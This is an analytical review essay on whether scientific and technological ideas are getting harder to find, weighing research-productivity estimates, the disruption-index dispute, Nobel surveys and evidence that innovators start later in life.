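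Guzey and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters for life expectancy. By their count, the number of researchers rose 4.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. Research productivity fell 1.9-fold when measured in percentages. They also tried a logarithmic unit, reasoning that each additional year of life is harder to gain because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. With that unit, research productivity rose 1.2-fold.

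Bloom and colleagues admit that they chose their unit for convenience. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency for chips, but not for medicine. It also means their paper does not count ideas in the ordinary sense.

The choice of unit matters much less for crops. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields grew in straight lines, so percentages exaggerate the decline. But when a yield doubles in a straight line, its percentage growth rate only halves. Measuring growth in bushels instead reduces the fall for corn from 50-fold to about 25-fold.

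Guzey and colleagues also argue that no study of transistors can settle whether discovery in general is getting harder, since an economist a century earlier would have studied gears or vacuum tubes and missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues agree, and base the general claim on national total factor productivity (TFP) instead. Guzey and colleagues reject that too, because they consider TFP a terrible measure of innovation. TFP has real faults, but research productivity could have held steady since the 1930s only if TFP missed nearly all recent progress, which is hard to believe.

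It took 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling every two years. That finding about effort survives these objections because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines an idea.

### Constant steps or constant percentages

A related criticism concerns the shape of national growth. The straight line that Jones, López-Salido and Philippon drew through American productivity extends Philippon's earlier paper. *Additive Growth* (2022) found that productivity rises by constant amounts in many countries and periods. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports that Philippon used British data for 1600 to 1914 and American data from 1890. He needed more than one line to cover four centuries because the size of the yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930.

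His model suggests stable progress in the United States, but a real slowdown in the euro area since the late 1990s. It also implies that percentage growth will fall towards zero even as yearly gains in living standards grow. In their newer paper, Jones and colleagues report that a Bayesian test, which uses data to update an initial belief, favours constant steps in the United States even when the initial belief in them is low. Professional forecasters' predictions fit the same pattern.

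A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online forum thread, summarises a critique of the comparison. According to the critique, exponential curves fit better over long periods if both models are treated fairly, and the straight line's advantage in recent data comes mostly from how the models handle random error. The breaks are another reason for doubt, because a series of straight segments, each steeper than the last, can closely resemble an exponential curve, and an analyst who may choose where the segments join can fit many shapes.

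Output per researcher in the United States has fallen about 23-fold since the 1930s even if economists count progress in constant steps, so the dispute over how to count progress makes little difference here.

Philippon's breaks raise a different problem for forecasts based on β. By his account, the pace of American progress last changed around 1930, before most of the growth in research effort, so a large increase in the number of researchers did not cause the change. A β estimated from the decades since then would not predict another such change.

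### Weaker recruits

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing R&D spending by graduates' average pay, which allows for weaker recruits only if the average graduate stays equally able. As more people go to college, graduates' average ability may fall. Their average pay would then rise more slowly than the pay of someone with a fixed level of talent, so this method would overstate the growth of research effort.

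The share of the American workforce in research tripled after the 1960s. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that this growth brought in many less able researchers. That would follow if the people best suited to research had already become researchers, but if people choose research for other reasons, the new recruits might be just as good.

To estimate how researchers' average ability has changed, Ekerdt and Wu looked at people who changed jobs, assuming that those closest to the borderline between two careers are the most likely to switch. Researchers who left for other graduate work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the borderline researcher is weaker than the average one. Ekerdt and Wu used this finding and the growing spread of researchers' pay in a model of how people choose their education and career. The model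 implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. An appendix to a later version (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026) puts the fall at 52.6 per cent by 2021.

Nearly all of the decline comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who go into research has fallen, which slightly raised average ability.

The appendix also includes evidence from outside the model. Young Americans in two long-running surveys took the same military aptitude test. Those who went into science and engineering had lower and more varied scores in the later survey than in the earlier one, while everyone else's scores barely changed. In patent records, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent.

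The patent comparison is weaker support than it looks, because later inventors could be equally talented and still receive fewer citations. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that these inventors may have had less experience, or that the burden of knowledge may have made their early careers less productive. The main estimate also depends strongly on the growing spread of pay among graduates. Ekerdt and Wu interpret that spread as a wider range of ability, but pay can become more unequal for many other reasons.

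Even at face value, a halving of ability explains only part of the fall in research productivity. Research productivity fell eight-fold from the 1960s to the 2000s. If ability halved over about the same period, that accounts for a factor of two and leaves a factor of four unexplained. Bloom and colleagues reached a similar result before the estimate existed. To allow roughly for less talented graduates, they recalculated everything with a wage that rises 1 percentage point a year faster. This reduced the annual fall in research productivity in the US economy from 5.1 to 4.1 per cent, and β from 3.1 to 2.5. Their allowance was close to Ekerdt and Wu's first estimate, which works out at about 1.2 points a year.

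The finding matters more for forecasts. A profession cannot expand its share of the workforce forever, so the fall in ability should stop when the expansion does, and it would not affect identical copies of an AI researcher. The part of the decline that comes from accumulated discoveries is permanent. In the standard model, long-run growth in technology equals growth in the workforce divided by β. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that earlier work overestimated β, and so underestimated future growth, because it treated the whole decline as permanent. Their correction multiplies the growth forecast by 1.85, which in the simplest version adds half a percentage point a year to income growth.

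### Patents that do not turn into growth

All the national estimates infer ideas from growth, so anything else that held growth back would look like a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure ideas separately from growth by counting patents. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of every private American employer from 1977 to 2021. Over that period R&D spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same divergence Bloom and colleagues found.

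The numbers of patents, citations and "breakthrough" patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D all rose between 1977 and 2017. Among the listed firms in Compustat, patents per dollar fell. However, Compustat covers a shrinking part of American invention, with its firms' share of patents dropping from 63 to 55 per cent. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 to 12 per cent, as information and professional-service firms overtook them. Researchers who study only listed firms or manufacturers may therefore find a decline that did not occur in the rest of the economy.

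Fort and colleagues also measured how a firm's patenting changes when it raises its R&D. In the late 1970s, a 10 per cent increase in R&D was associated with 2.6 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s with 4.8 per cent more. This measure is closer to λ, the response to added effort, than to β. For evidence closer to β, they tested whether firms with a given amount of R&D received fewer patents over the decades. Only two of the 18 versions of the test showed a clear decline.

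Fort and colleagues found no weakening in the link between patents and firms' growth. They argue that the link would have weakened if patents had become easier to obtain or less valuable. Firms whose patent holdings grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this relationship was strongest in the most recent years. The growth that patents did not predict weakened, particularly after 2002.

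This is a serious challenge to the claim that American companies have run short of inventions, but it leaves two gaps. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be among those nobody patents. They also test patent quality by looking at the firm that owns the patent, which can gain sales by taking business from a competitor without making the economy more productive. Fort and colleagues suggest that part of the lost growth may come from firms learning less from one another's ideas. If so, inventions may be as numerous as before but less useful to everyone else, and whether ideas have become harder to find is partly a matter of definition.

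Another study using Census data supports this reading. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the effect of R&D on productivity rose sharply in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They infer that growth stagnated anyway because rivals overtake each other more quickly, which makes R&D obsolete sooner. If so, companies have to do more research just to keep their place. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* places the problem at a later stage, suggesting that ideas may have become harder to sell.

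None of this applies well to Moore's law or crop yields, because Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself in those cases. The number of transistors on a chip does not depend on whether a company found customers or whether a rival copied it. Fort and colleagues therefore weaken the case that research productivity is falling much more for the US economy and listed firms than for chips and corn.

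### What an input-output ratio can show

The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption in Romer's model that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed percentage rate of growth. The assumption fails for chips, most crops and the national economy, and none of the corrections comes close to changing that result. Why it fails is a separate question. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* calls low-hanging fruit and the burden of knowledge intuitive explanations for the gap between research and growth, but argues for checking other explanations before concluding anything about the nature of ideas.

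Output per researcher cannot distinguish between a shortage of easy discoveries and growth in what researchers need to know. Suppose two laboratories each employ ten researchers and make ten discoveries a year. Thirty years later, each needs twenty researchers to make the same number. In one, each researcher still knows everything relevant to the work, but a discovery takes twice as many experiments because the easy ones have already been made. In the other, a discovery takes no more experiments than before, but the subject has grown so large that it takes two specialists to cover what one person used to. Output per researcher has halved in both laboratories.

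Longer university training mostly falls outside R&D budgets, so it cannot explain why chip companies needed 18 times as many researchers. If the burden of knowledge contributed to that increase, it did so through narrower expertise or through the hours experienced engineers spend training new ones.

It is equally hard to tell whether the recovery in drug research came from new low-hanging fruit or a lighter training burden. Genetic evidence may have led companies to promising targets that nobody had tried. It may also have let researchers pick good targets without years of experience in a disease. Either change would raise drug approvals per dollar.

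## Citations and expert judgment as measures of discovery

Transistor counts and crop yields measure technology. Most scientific discoveries never become anything so easy to count, so science could slow down without those figures showing it. To measure discovery more directly, researchers have used citations (the references that papers make to earlier work) and the opinions of working scientists.

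### The disruption index

A paper's citation count shows how much attention it received, but not whether it changed the direction of its field. The *disruption index*, or CD index (for "consolidation" and "disruption"), is meant to measure such changes, based on whether later papers cite a paper alone or together with the work it built on.

Suppose ten later papers cite a particular paper (the "focal" paper), its sources, or both. Six cite only the focal paper, three cite it and at least one of its sources, and one cites only the sources. The score is (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3. In general,

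CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the focal paper, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Scores run from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites the focal paper alone. Analysts usually count citations from the first five years after publication.

The reasoning is that later authors stop citing work that a discovery has made obsolete. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced rival models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, on calculating electronic structure, scores −0.22, because its users went on citing the earlier theorems it built on. Both pieces of work won Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean a paper was unimportant.

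### A steep fall in every field

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Average scores fell in every broad field. The table gives the smallest and largest proportional falls for papers and for patents, using figures from an earlier version of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021).

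| Field | Average score at the start | Average score in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

The number of highly disruptive papers and patents, by contrast, stayed almost constant. The average fell because authors published far more work with low scores. Taken at face value, these figures mean that progress slowed per researcher but not in total, much as Collison and Clancy described.

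Park and colleagues argued that exhausted low-hanging fruit is unlikely to explain the decline in disruption, since different fields would hardly run out of easy discoveries at similar times. They pointed instead to researchers drawing on a narrower range of knowledge. Researchers increasingly cite the same few papers, their own earlier papers, and older work, and all three habits are associated with lower disruption scores. This resembles the burden of knowledge, in that researchers who cannot keep up with a growing literature fall back on the part they know.

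The argument from similar timing is weaker than it looks, because a flaw in the databases or the index would also make scores fall together in every field. Critics soon proposed several such flaws.

### Records without references

Under this formula, a paper with no references gets the maximum score of 1 after a single citation, because no later paper can cite its sources and B and R are therefore both zero. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score in the data behind the 2023 study. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the study's charts of the score distribution, but the averages still included them.

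Most of these records appear to score 1 because their references are missing. Among patents with the maximum score, 78 per cent had no recorded references. For papers, the share was 97 per cent in SciSciNet, a free database that Holst and colleagues used because the original study's source, Web of Science, is closed. They then checked the original documents for a random 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

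Better record-keeping can lower the average disruption score, because a record with no references scores 1. If papers with complete records averaged 0 every year, and the share of records lacking references fell from 40 per cent in 1945 to 4 per cent in 2010, the overall average would fall from 0.40 to 0.04 even though no paper had become less disruptive. When Holst and colleagues removed every record with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

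The 2023 study included a test that might have caught this. It compared the real scores with scores calculated after shuffling the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. But a paper with no references still has none after shuffling, so it still scores 1. Holst and colleagues found that the average score in the shuffled data fell almost exactly as the real average did.

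The steady number of highly disruptive works is open to the same doubt, because any record that has lost its references counts as highly disruptive if someone cites it once.

### Longer reference lists

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) raises a problem that would remain even in a perfect database. Authors now list many more references than they used to. A paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its sources, which pushes its disruption index towards zero.

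Suppose the focal paper in the example above had listed forty sources instead of ten, and 21 later papers, rather than one, had cited those sources but not the paper itself. The score would fall from 3/10 to 3/30, or 0.1, even though the same nine papers cited the focal paper in the same way.

Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They still found a decline when they adjusted the index for longer reference lists and when they used statistical models that control for the number of references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli re-analysed the trend with their own controls in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025). They concluded that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

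The two results conflict less than they seem to. The re-analysis covers 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, but *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that the steepest decline came earlier, between 1945 and 1990. It also objects that Petersen's team left out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which may remove some of the most disruptive work. But if most of the decline happened before 1990, it happened when records were worst, and it is poor evidence that science has slowed down recently.

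### Patents older than the database

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, found a separate gap in the patent data. The study that reported a decline in disruptiveness used American patents from 1976 onwards, so references to older patents were missing. An inventor in 1980 mostly built on patents from before 1976, and so appeared to have built on almost nothing. By 2010 far fewer references went back that far. Macher and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the reported decline in patents' disruptiveness to this cut-off.

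The University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive* reports that restoring the older references lowers the average score for patents in 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09. By 2005 the score had still fallen by more than half, to 0.04, but that is a drop of only 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The number of strongly disruptive patents rose over the long term.

### The reply

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) responded to the point about missing references. They applied Holst and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts separately for records with no references, to the original data. The score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and the score for patents by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. Both declines are far too large to be due to chance.

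They compare the fall for papers to the gap between an average paper, which scores 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131. This comparison makes the fall sound enormous, but it also shows how tightly scores cluster near zero, since less than a tenth of a point separates ordinary papers from some of the most celebrated ones. A fall of that size is a real change in how authors cite, but it doesn't mean that typical papers were once of Nobel quality.

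Park and colleagues also challenged the critics' data. The share of records without references is nearly three times as large in SciSciNet as in the original data. They linked SciSciNet's records to another database and found that a fifth of the matched sample was not research. This material included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. It fell from 40 to 8 per cent of the sample between 1945 and 2010, which could produce a false decline even if no references were missing.

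Of the hundred papers that Holst and colleagues checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references of 45. The hand check is therefore good evidence of errors in SciSciNet but much weaker evidence of errors in the original Web of Science data. However, the 972,161 papers with the maximum score were in Web of Science, and removing them almost erased the decline there too.

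Park's team add that some great papers, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography, really have no references, and that excluding them would be wrong. That is a fair reason to keep them in a list of important work, but not to let them determine an average, because the formula gives the same perfect score to any unremarkable paper without references, as long as someone cites it.

On the shuffling test, they reply that the standard index is unsuitable for comparing averages, because shuffling preserves the number of later papers that cite only the sources. With a version of the index that excludes those papers, real scores decline while shuffled scores stay flat. However, random citations almost never link a later paper to both the focal paper and its sources, so the shuffled scores sit close to 1 in every year and could hardly have declined.

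### How much of the decline remains

| | Original estimate | After correction | What the correction allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1945–2010 | Fall of 0.36 (physical sciences) to 0.48 (social sciences) | Fall of 0.08 | Records without references, and changes in citing habits |
| Patents, 1980–2010 | Fall of 0.24 (computers) to 0.35 (drugs) | Fall of 0.16 | Records without references, and changes in citing habits |
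| Patents, from 1980 | Starts at 0.39 | Starts at 0.09, falls to 0.04 by 2005 | References to patents from before 1976 |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the corrected figures in the first two come from a statistical model and the original ones are simple averages. Even so, both sides can claim to be right, because about four-fifths of the decline for papers disappears after correction but the rest is statistically significant. The first correction leaves more of the decline for patents than the second does, probably because it deals only with patents that have lost all their references. A patent that has lost nine references out of ten also gets too high a score.

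*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the Belgian group first submitted its criticism. In a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, Vincent Ginis said that almost all of the reported decline disappears, but that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. The title of the published critique is more cautious than the 2024 title and says the errors "can partially drive" the decline. In a statement from INSEAD, the business school where Park works, Funk said that the finding "holds every time".

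The exchange did not settle the matter. Curry and Waltman (2026) note in *Disruption eruption* that Holst's group has since posted a further reply, and that each side accuses the other of misrepresentation. They blame much of the trouble on a closed database, which Park's team could not share and outsiders could not check. In October, *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) reported hints of a compromise and quoted Funk himself calling citations "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

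### Other measures of disruption

Funk and his two co-authors on the 2023 study also cite the number of studies that agree with them. In a paper with Wu and others, they list 105 studies with evidence on trends in disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. That count overstates the support, because dozens of these studies apply some version of the same index to overlapping databases and so would share its faults.

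The studies that use no citations are more valuable, because missing references cannot explain their results. One group of researchers analysed the text of American patents and found that the average "disruptive potential" had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others found that new firms displace established ones less often, and that new models of car and mobile phone differ less from earlier ones. But these studies cover inventions, markets, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, so they are weak evidence about scientific discovery.

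Disruption rose in fetal surgery, and in AI research after 2014. These exceptions fit both theories of rising difficulty, which predict faster progress in newly opened fields. A simple fault in the index would not favour such fields. However, another study found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades.

Some critics doubt that the index measures innovation at all. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a reassessment by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who found that a high score in the social sciences usually reflects relabelled ideas, missing citations, or subfields that ignore each other. This matters for the 2023 study because the social sciences had its highest starting score. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) objects to a recent *Science* paper that used such scores to argue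 that older academics do less innovative work and to question the lack of mandatory retirement.

The safest conclusion from the index is that authors today are somewhat more likely than authors in the 1950s to cite a paper together with its sources. This could mean that new work replaces old work less often, or that authors now give credit more thoroughly. The index does not measure research productivity and is unsuitable for estimating β.

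### Large fields and their classics

Other studies use citations without the index. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see how a field's growth affects its most-cited papers. They found that in large fields these papers tend to stay on top from year to year, while other papers are cited less over time. This is the reverse of what one might expect if more papers brought more competition and new classics replaced old ones.

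In electrical engineering, one of their examples, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of all citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The share going to the least-cited half fell from 44 per cent to little more than 20 per cent.

Chu and Evans attribute this to limits on attention. A researcher who faces a few hundred new papers a year can read many of them and notice an unusual one. When there are tens of thousands, readers and reviewers rely on well-known work to make sense of new papers, and an idea that doesn't fit gets little discussion. New papers may also arrive so quickly that none can build a following before the next batch appears.

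If this is right, good ideas may go unnoticed, and part of the slowdown has nothing to do with exhausted discoveries or longer training. In the idea production function, this effect would belong mainly to λ, which describes how output responds to more research at one time, because it comes from many people publishing at once. Splitting a crowded field into smaller ones could therefore help, even if the remaining problems were just as hard.

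The finding is more reliable than the fall in disruption scores, since records without references hardly affect which papers are most cited, but its meaning is less certain. A stable set of classics could mean that researchers in a field have stopped listening to newcomers, that the field's foundations are sound, or that everyone uses the same standard method and cites the same paper for it. Engineers who cite an old algorithm thousands of times may still be making new discoveries with it.

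### Counting concepts in titles

The words in papers offer a check on citations. Park and colleagues divided the number of different words in paper titles by the total number of words, and found that this ratio fell by 76.5 to 88 per cent from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. They also found that verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" had replaced verbs such as "produce" and "measure".

The first result is hard to interpret, because the ratio of different words to total words falls in almost any growing body of text. Common words recur, so a longer text contains fewer new words per page. If the number of different words grows with the square root of the total, a reasonable approximation for ordinary language, a hundredfold increase in text lowers the ratio by 90 per cent. The ratio can therefore fall even while a field expands into new subjects.

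Staša Milojević avoided this problem in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) by taking samples with the same number of articles from each period and counting the distinct concepts in their titles. The count rises when scientists spread into new topics, but not when more of them publish on the same ones.

Her data covered 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine over 60 to 130 years. The range of concepts grew in some periods and stagnated in others, and these periods did not necessarily match changes in the growth of publications. Large teams covered a smaller range of concepts than small teams in the same number of articles.

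The measure is good evidence that the number of papers is a poor guide to the range of ideas science covers, but it doesn't show a general decline. It also counts every concept equally, so a new name for an old idea adds as much as the discovery of a new kind of particle.

### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

People can judge the importance of discoveries in a way that word counts don't capture. For their 2018 Atlantic essay *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked physicists from leading universities to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and choose the more important contribution to scientific understanding. A physicist might compare the discovery of the neutron with that of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

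In physics, 93 scientists made 1,370 such comparisons. Collison and Nielsen grouped the discoveries by the decade in which the work was done and calculated how often each decade's discoveries beat those from other decades. If every decade had been equally good, each would have won about half the time.

Physics discoveries from the 1910s, 1920s and 1930s, the decades of general relativity and quantum mechanics, ranked highest. Later decades ranked lower, with a partial recovery in the 1960s, when physicists found the cosmic microwave background and worked out much of the standard model of particle physics. The first decade of the century also ranked low, perhaps because the Nobel committee was still deciding what kind of work to reward; as late as 1912, it gave the prize for an automatic regulator for lighthouse lamps.

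In chemistry and medicine, however, scientists rated prizewinning discoveries from the second half of the century a little higher than those from the first half. Collison and Nielsen concluded that the most important breakthroughs arrive at roughly the same rate as before, although the world spends far more time and money on science.

Hindsight may bias the judges toward older discoveries, which have had longer to prove useful and are often taught to students, as quantum mechanics is to every physicist. But the same bias should affect chemists and biologists, who did not rate recent work lower. Either hindsight is not strong enough to explain the whole decline in physics, or chemistry and medicine improved by more than the survey suggests.

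Delays in awarding prizes are also hard to interpret. Collison and Nielsen left out physics after the 1980s because the committee had rewarded too little of it to compare, and they took that as a bad sign in itself. Park and colleagues likewise mention the growing gap between discoveries and their prizes as a sign that recent work falls short of earlier work. But the gap could also grow because more scientists deserve a prize, since the committee can honour at most three people in each field a year. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found the first planet around a Sun-like star in 1995 and received their prize in 2019, after Collison and Nielsen's survey.

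The survey still provides some evidence about the total amount of discovery, even though the limit on prizes means that fifty prizeworthy discoveries a year would produce no more winners than five. A committee with fifty candidates can choose a better winner than a committee with five, so winners should have improved if discoveries of every quality had become more common. In physics, the winners apparently did not improve. This inference assumes that the committee recognises the best work and that the best work falls within the prize's traditional subjects. Much of modern science, including most of computer science and geology, has no Nobel Prize of its own.

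The survey therefore supports the modest claim that leading physicists do not think the best discoveries of the 1970s and 1980s surpass those of the 1920s, even though the profession had grown much larger. It does not give an exact rate of decline, and none of the corrections to the citation data affect its results.

### Rewards that discourage new ideas

The economists Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen accept that science has stagnated but reject the usual explanations. In *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (2020), they argue that universities and funders have come to judge scientists by citations, which draws them away from new ideas. Progress may therefore have slowed because fewer people are looking for good ideas, even if those ideas are no harder to find than before.

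Their model describes how an idea develops. At first the idea is raw, and scientists who work on it mostly fail. Even their successes attract few citations, because hardly anyone else studies the subject. If enough people persist, the idea matures and leads to a breakthrough. After that it supports years of safe, incremental papers, with a large audience to cite them.

A scientist who wants citations does best to join a line of research at the incremental stage. When rewards depend more heavily on citations, fewer scientists do the early work that this stage depends on, and more ideas are abandoned before anyone learns whether they were any good. The early stage can be long. In the case of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, Japanese researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but the papers showing how to use them for gene editing didn't appear until 2012.

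Bhattacharya and Packalen propose measuring novelty as well as influence, for example by checking how recent the ideas in a paper's text are. They found that a paper's novelty and its citation count are related but clearly distinct, so a scientist could score well on one and badly on the other. If universities rewarded both, scientists might explore more.

Unlike the others, this explanation is hopeful, because employers can change how they promote people, while accumulated knowledge doesn't go away. It would also explain some of what Chu and Evans found, since authors who want citations have good reason to write about a field's established classics.

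However, the timing fits poorly. The first large citation index for science appeared in 1964, and universities took decades to make heavy use of citation figures. Physicists' ratings of Nobel-winning work had already dropped by then, and disruption scores, though of uncertain value, fell fastest in the early part of the record.

The theory is even harder to apply to industry. Chip makers and seed companies do not promote their engineers for citations, yet they needed many times more researchers to maintain the same rate of improvement. Academic rewards could explain this only indirectly, if companies had come to depend on basic research that universities were no longer doing.

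## Age, length of training, teams and specialisation

If researchers have more to learn than earlier generations did, they should make their first discoveries later, specialise more narrowly and depend more on colleagues. Records of patents, prizes and grants show that all of these changes have happened, but an older population or a shortage of academic jobs could also have caused some of them.

### First patents

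Benjamin Jones compared his burden-of-knowledge model with data on US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he wrote a program to look up inventors by name and postcode on AnyBirthday.com, a website built from public records. The program found birth dates for about 56,000 people.

Because the names go back only to 1975, an inventor who seems new may have patented before. Jones therefore studied people who received their first recorded patent after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time. Their average age at that patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. He treats a first patent as a sign that training has ended, since inventors' later patents follow quickly and the gaps between them have not grown.

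He measured specialisation by checking whether an inventor working alone stayed in the same technology class from one patent to the next. He looked at solo inventors because someone on a team can enter a new field by relying on a colleague who knows it. To measure how much knowledge lies behind a patent, he counted the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on.

The paper reports six facts, one for each cell of this table.

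| | Change over time | In areas with deeper knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years a decade | Almost the same |
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in the late 1990s | More |
| Chance that a solo inventor changes field | Down about 6% a decade | Lower |

Teams grew in all 36 technology categories that Jones examined, and solo inventors became less likely to change field in 34 of them. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, and patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41.

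Surprisingly, inventors start at the same age however deep the knowledge in their field. The average first patent came at 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, even though drug research might seem to require longer training than furniture design. Jones's model explains this because people in it respond to deeper knowledge by specialising more rather than training for longer.

The pattern could also come from degree timetables, which are similar in most subjects. If they lengthened for unrelated reasons, first patents would come later in every field at once. The age limits also compress any differences, since each average has to fall between 25 and 35, although Jones found similar results with other limits.

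The rise in age is the least certain of the six facts. It was measured over only fourteen years, so the total increase is less than a year, and the baby boom may account for part of it. In 1985 there were more Americans aged 25 than aged 35, but by 1999 there were more aged 35. This shift would raise the average age of new inventors even if nobody started later.

The sample is not random either. Patents gave a postcode only when the inventor had not yet signed the rights over to an employer, and the website matched only a quarter of the inventors with postcodes. The birth dates therefore cover 7.5 per cent of American inventors, all of whom had worked independently at least once. Jones found that adjusting for this made little difference to the age trend. Teams grew and expertise narrowed within the sample, as in the full data, but at different rates.

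### Nobel laureates and great inventors

Prize records cover a much longer period. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) collected the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates did their winning work and the ages of 286 inventors listed in almanacs of technology. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth.

Some of that increase must come from an older population. Suppose 25-year-olds are twice as likely as 50-year-olds to make a great discovery. The older group makes a third of the discoveries if the two groups are the same size, but 60 per cent if there are three older researchers for every younger one, even though nobody's abilities have changed.

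Jones combined the ages of American innovators with census data to separate the effect of an ageing population from changes in when people do their best work. He estimates that the ageing population explains about 40 per cent of the eight-year rise and that these changes explain the other 60 per cent. Between 1900 and 2000, the age at which the average innovator became active rose from about 23 to about 31, and the most productive age rose from around 30 to nearly 40. Innovators did not make up for the later start by achieving more after middle age.

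The almanac inventors, who did not have to wait for a committee, show nearly the same trend as the Nobel laureates. This suggests that the laureates' trend does not come mainly from how the prize is awarded, though committees might have come to favour older candidates, and longer lives help older discoverers survive until the prize arrives.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) also compared innovators with athletes. The ages of baseball's most valuable players and of people who broke world records in athletics did not rise over time. He acknowledges that this comparison is limited. No one over 40 has won either distinction, so an increase in the number of 50-year-olds could hardly affect these ages.

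Longer training accounts for part of the late start. The age at which Nobel laureates received their highest degree rose by about four years over the century, which is half of the eight-year delay. Postdoctoral training may explain some of the rest.

The world wars provide a test of whether training can be skipped. Jones looked at future laureates who were between their first and final degrees when a war began. They finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Those in training when the Second World War began also made their great discoveries two to three years later, though the First World War had little such effect. People who lose years of training apparently have to make them up before they can do important work. This is good evidence that training matters, but it doesn't show whether later generations needed more of it.

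Jones estimates that the late start reduces an innovator's lifetime potential by 30 per cent. He calculates that a research worker at the end of the twentieth century added only about 30 per cent as much to productivity as one in 1900, and attributes nearly half of that fall to shorter careers.

That share looks too high. The total fall was about 3.3-fold, and losing 30 per cent of output accounts for only a 1.4-fold fall, which leaves a 2.3-fold fall to explain. Also, students who have not started research mostly don't count as research workers. A late start therefore lowers yearly output per worker only if the missing years would have been unusually productive, or if employers pay people for research while they are still training, as many laboratories do.

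### When physicists got younger

The rise in age was uneven. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) examined 525 laureates in three fields and found that discoverers in each field were much older by the end of the century.

| Average age at prizewinning work | Before 1905 | After 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

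The age at which physics laureates did their prize-winning work fell in the early twentieth century and then rose. Around 60 per cent of early laureates had done it by age 40. That share peaked at 78 per cent in 1934, then fell to 19 per cent by 2000. The share who had done it by age 30 reached 31 per cent in 1923 and later fell almost to zero.

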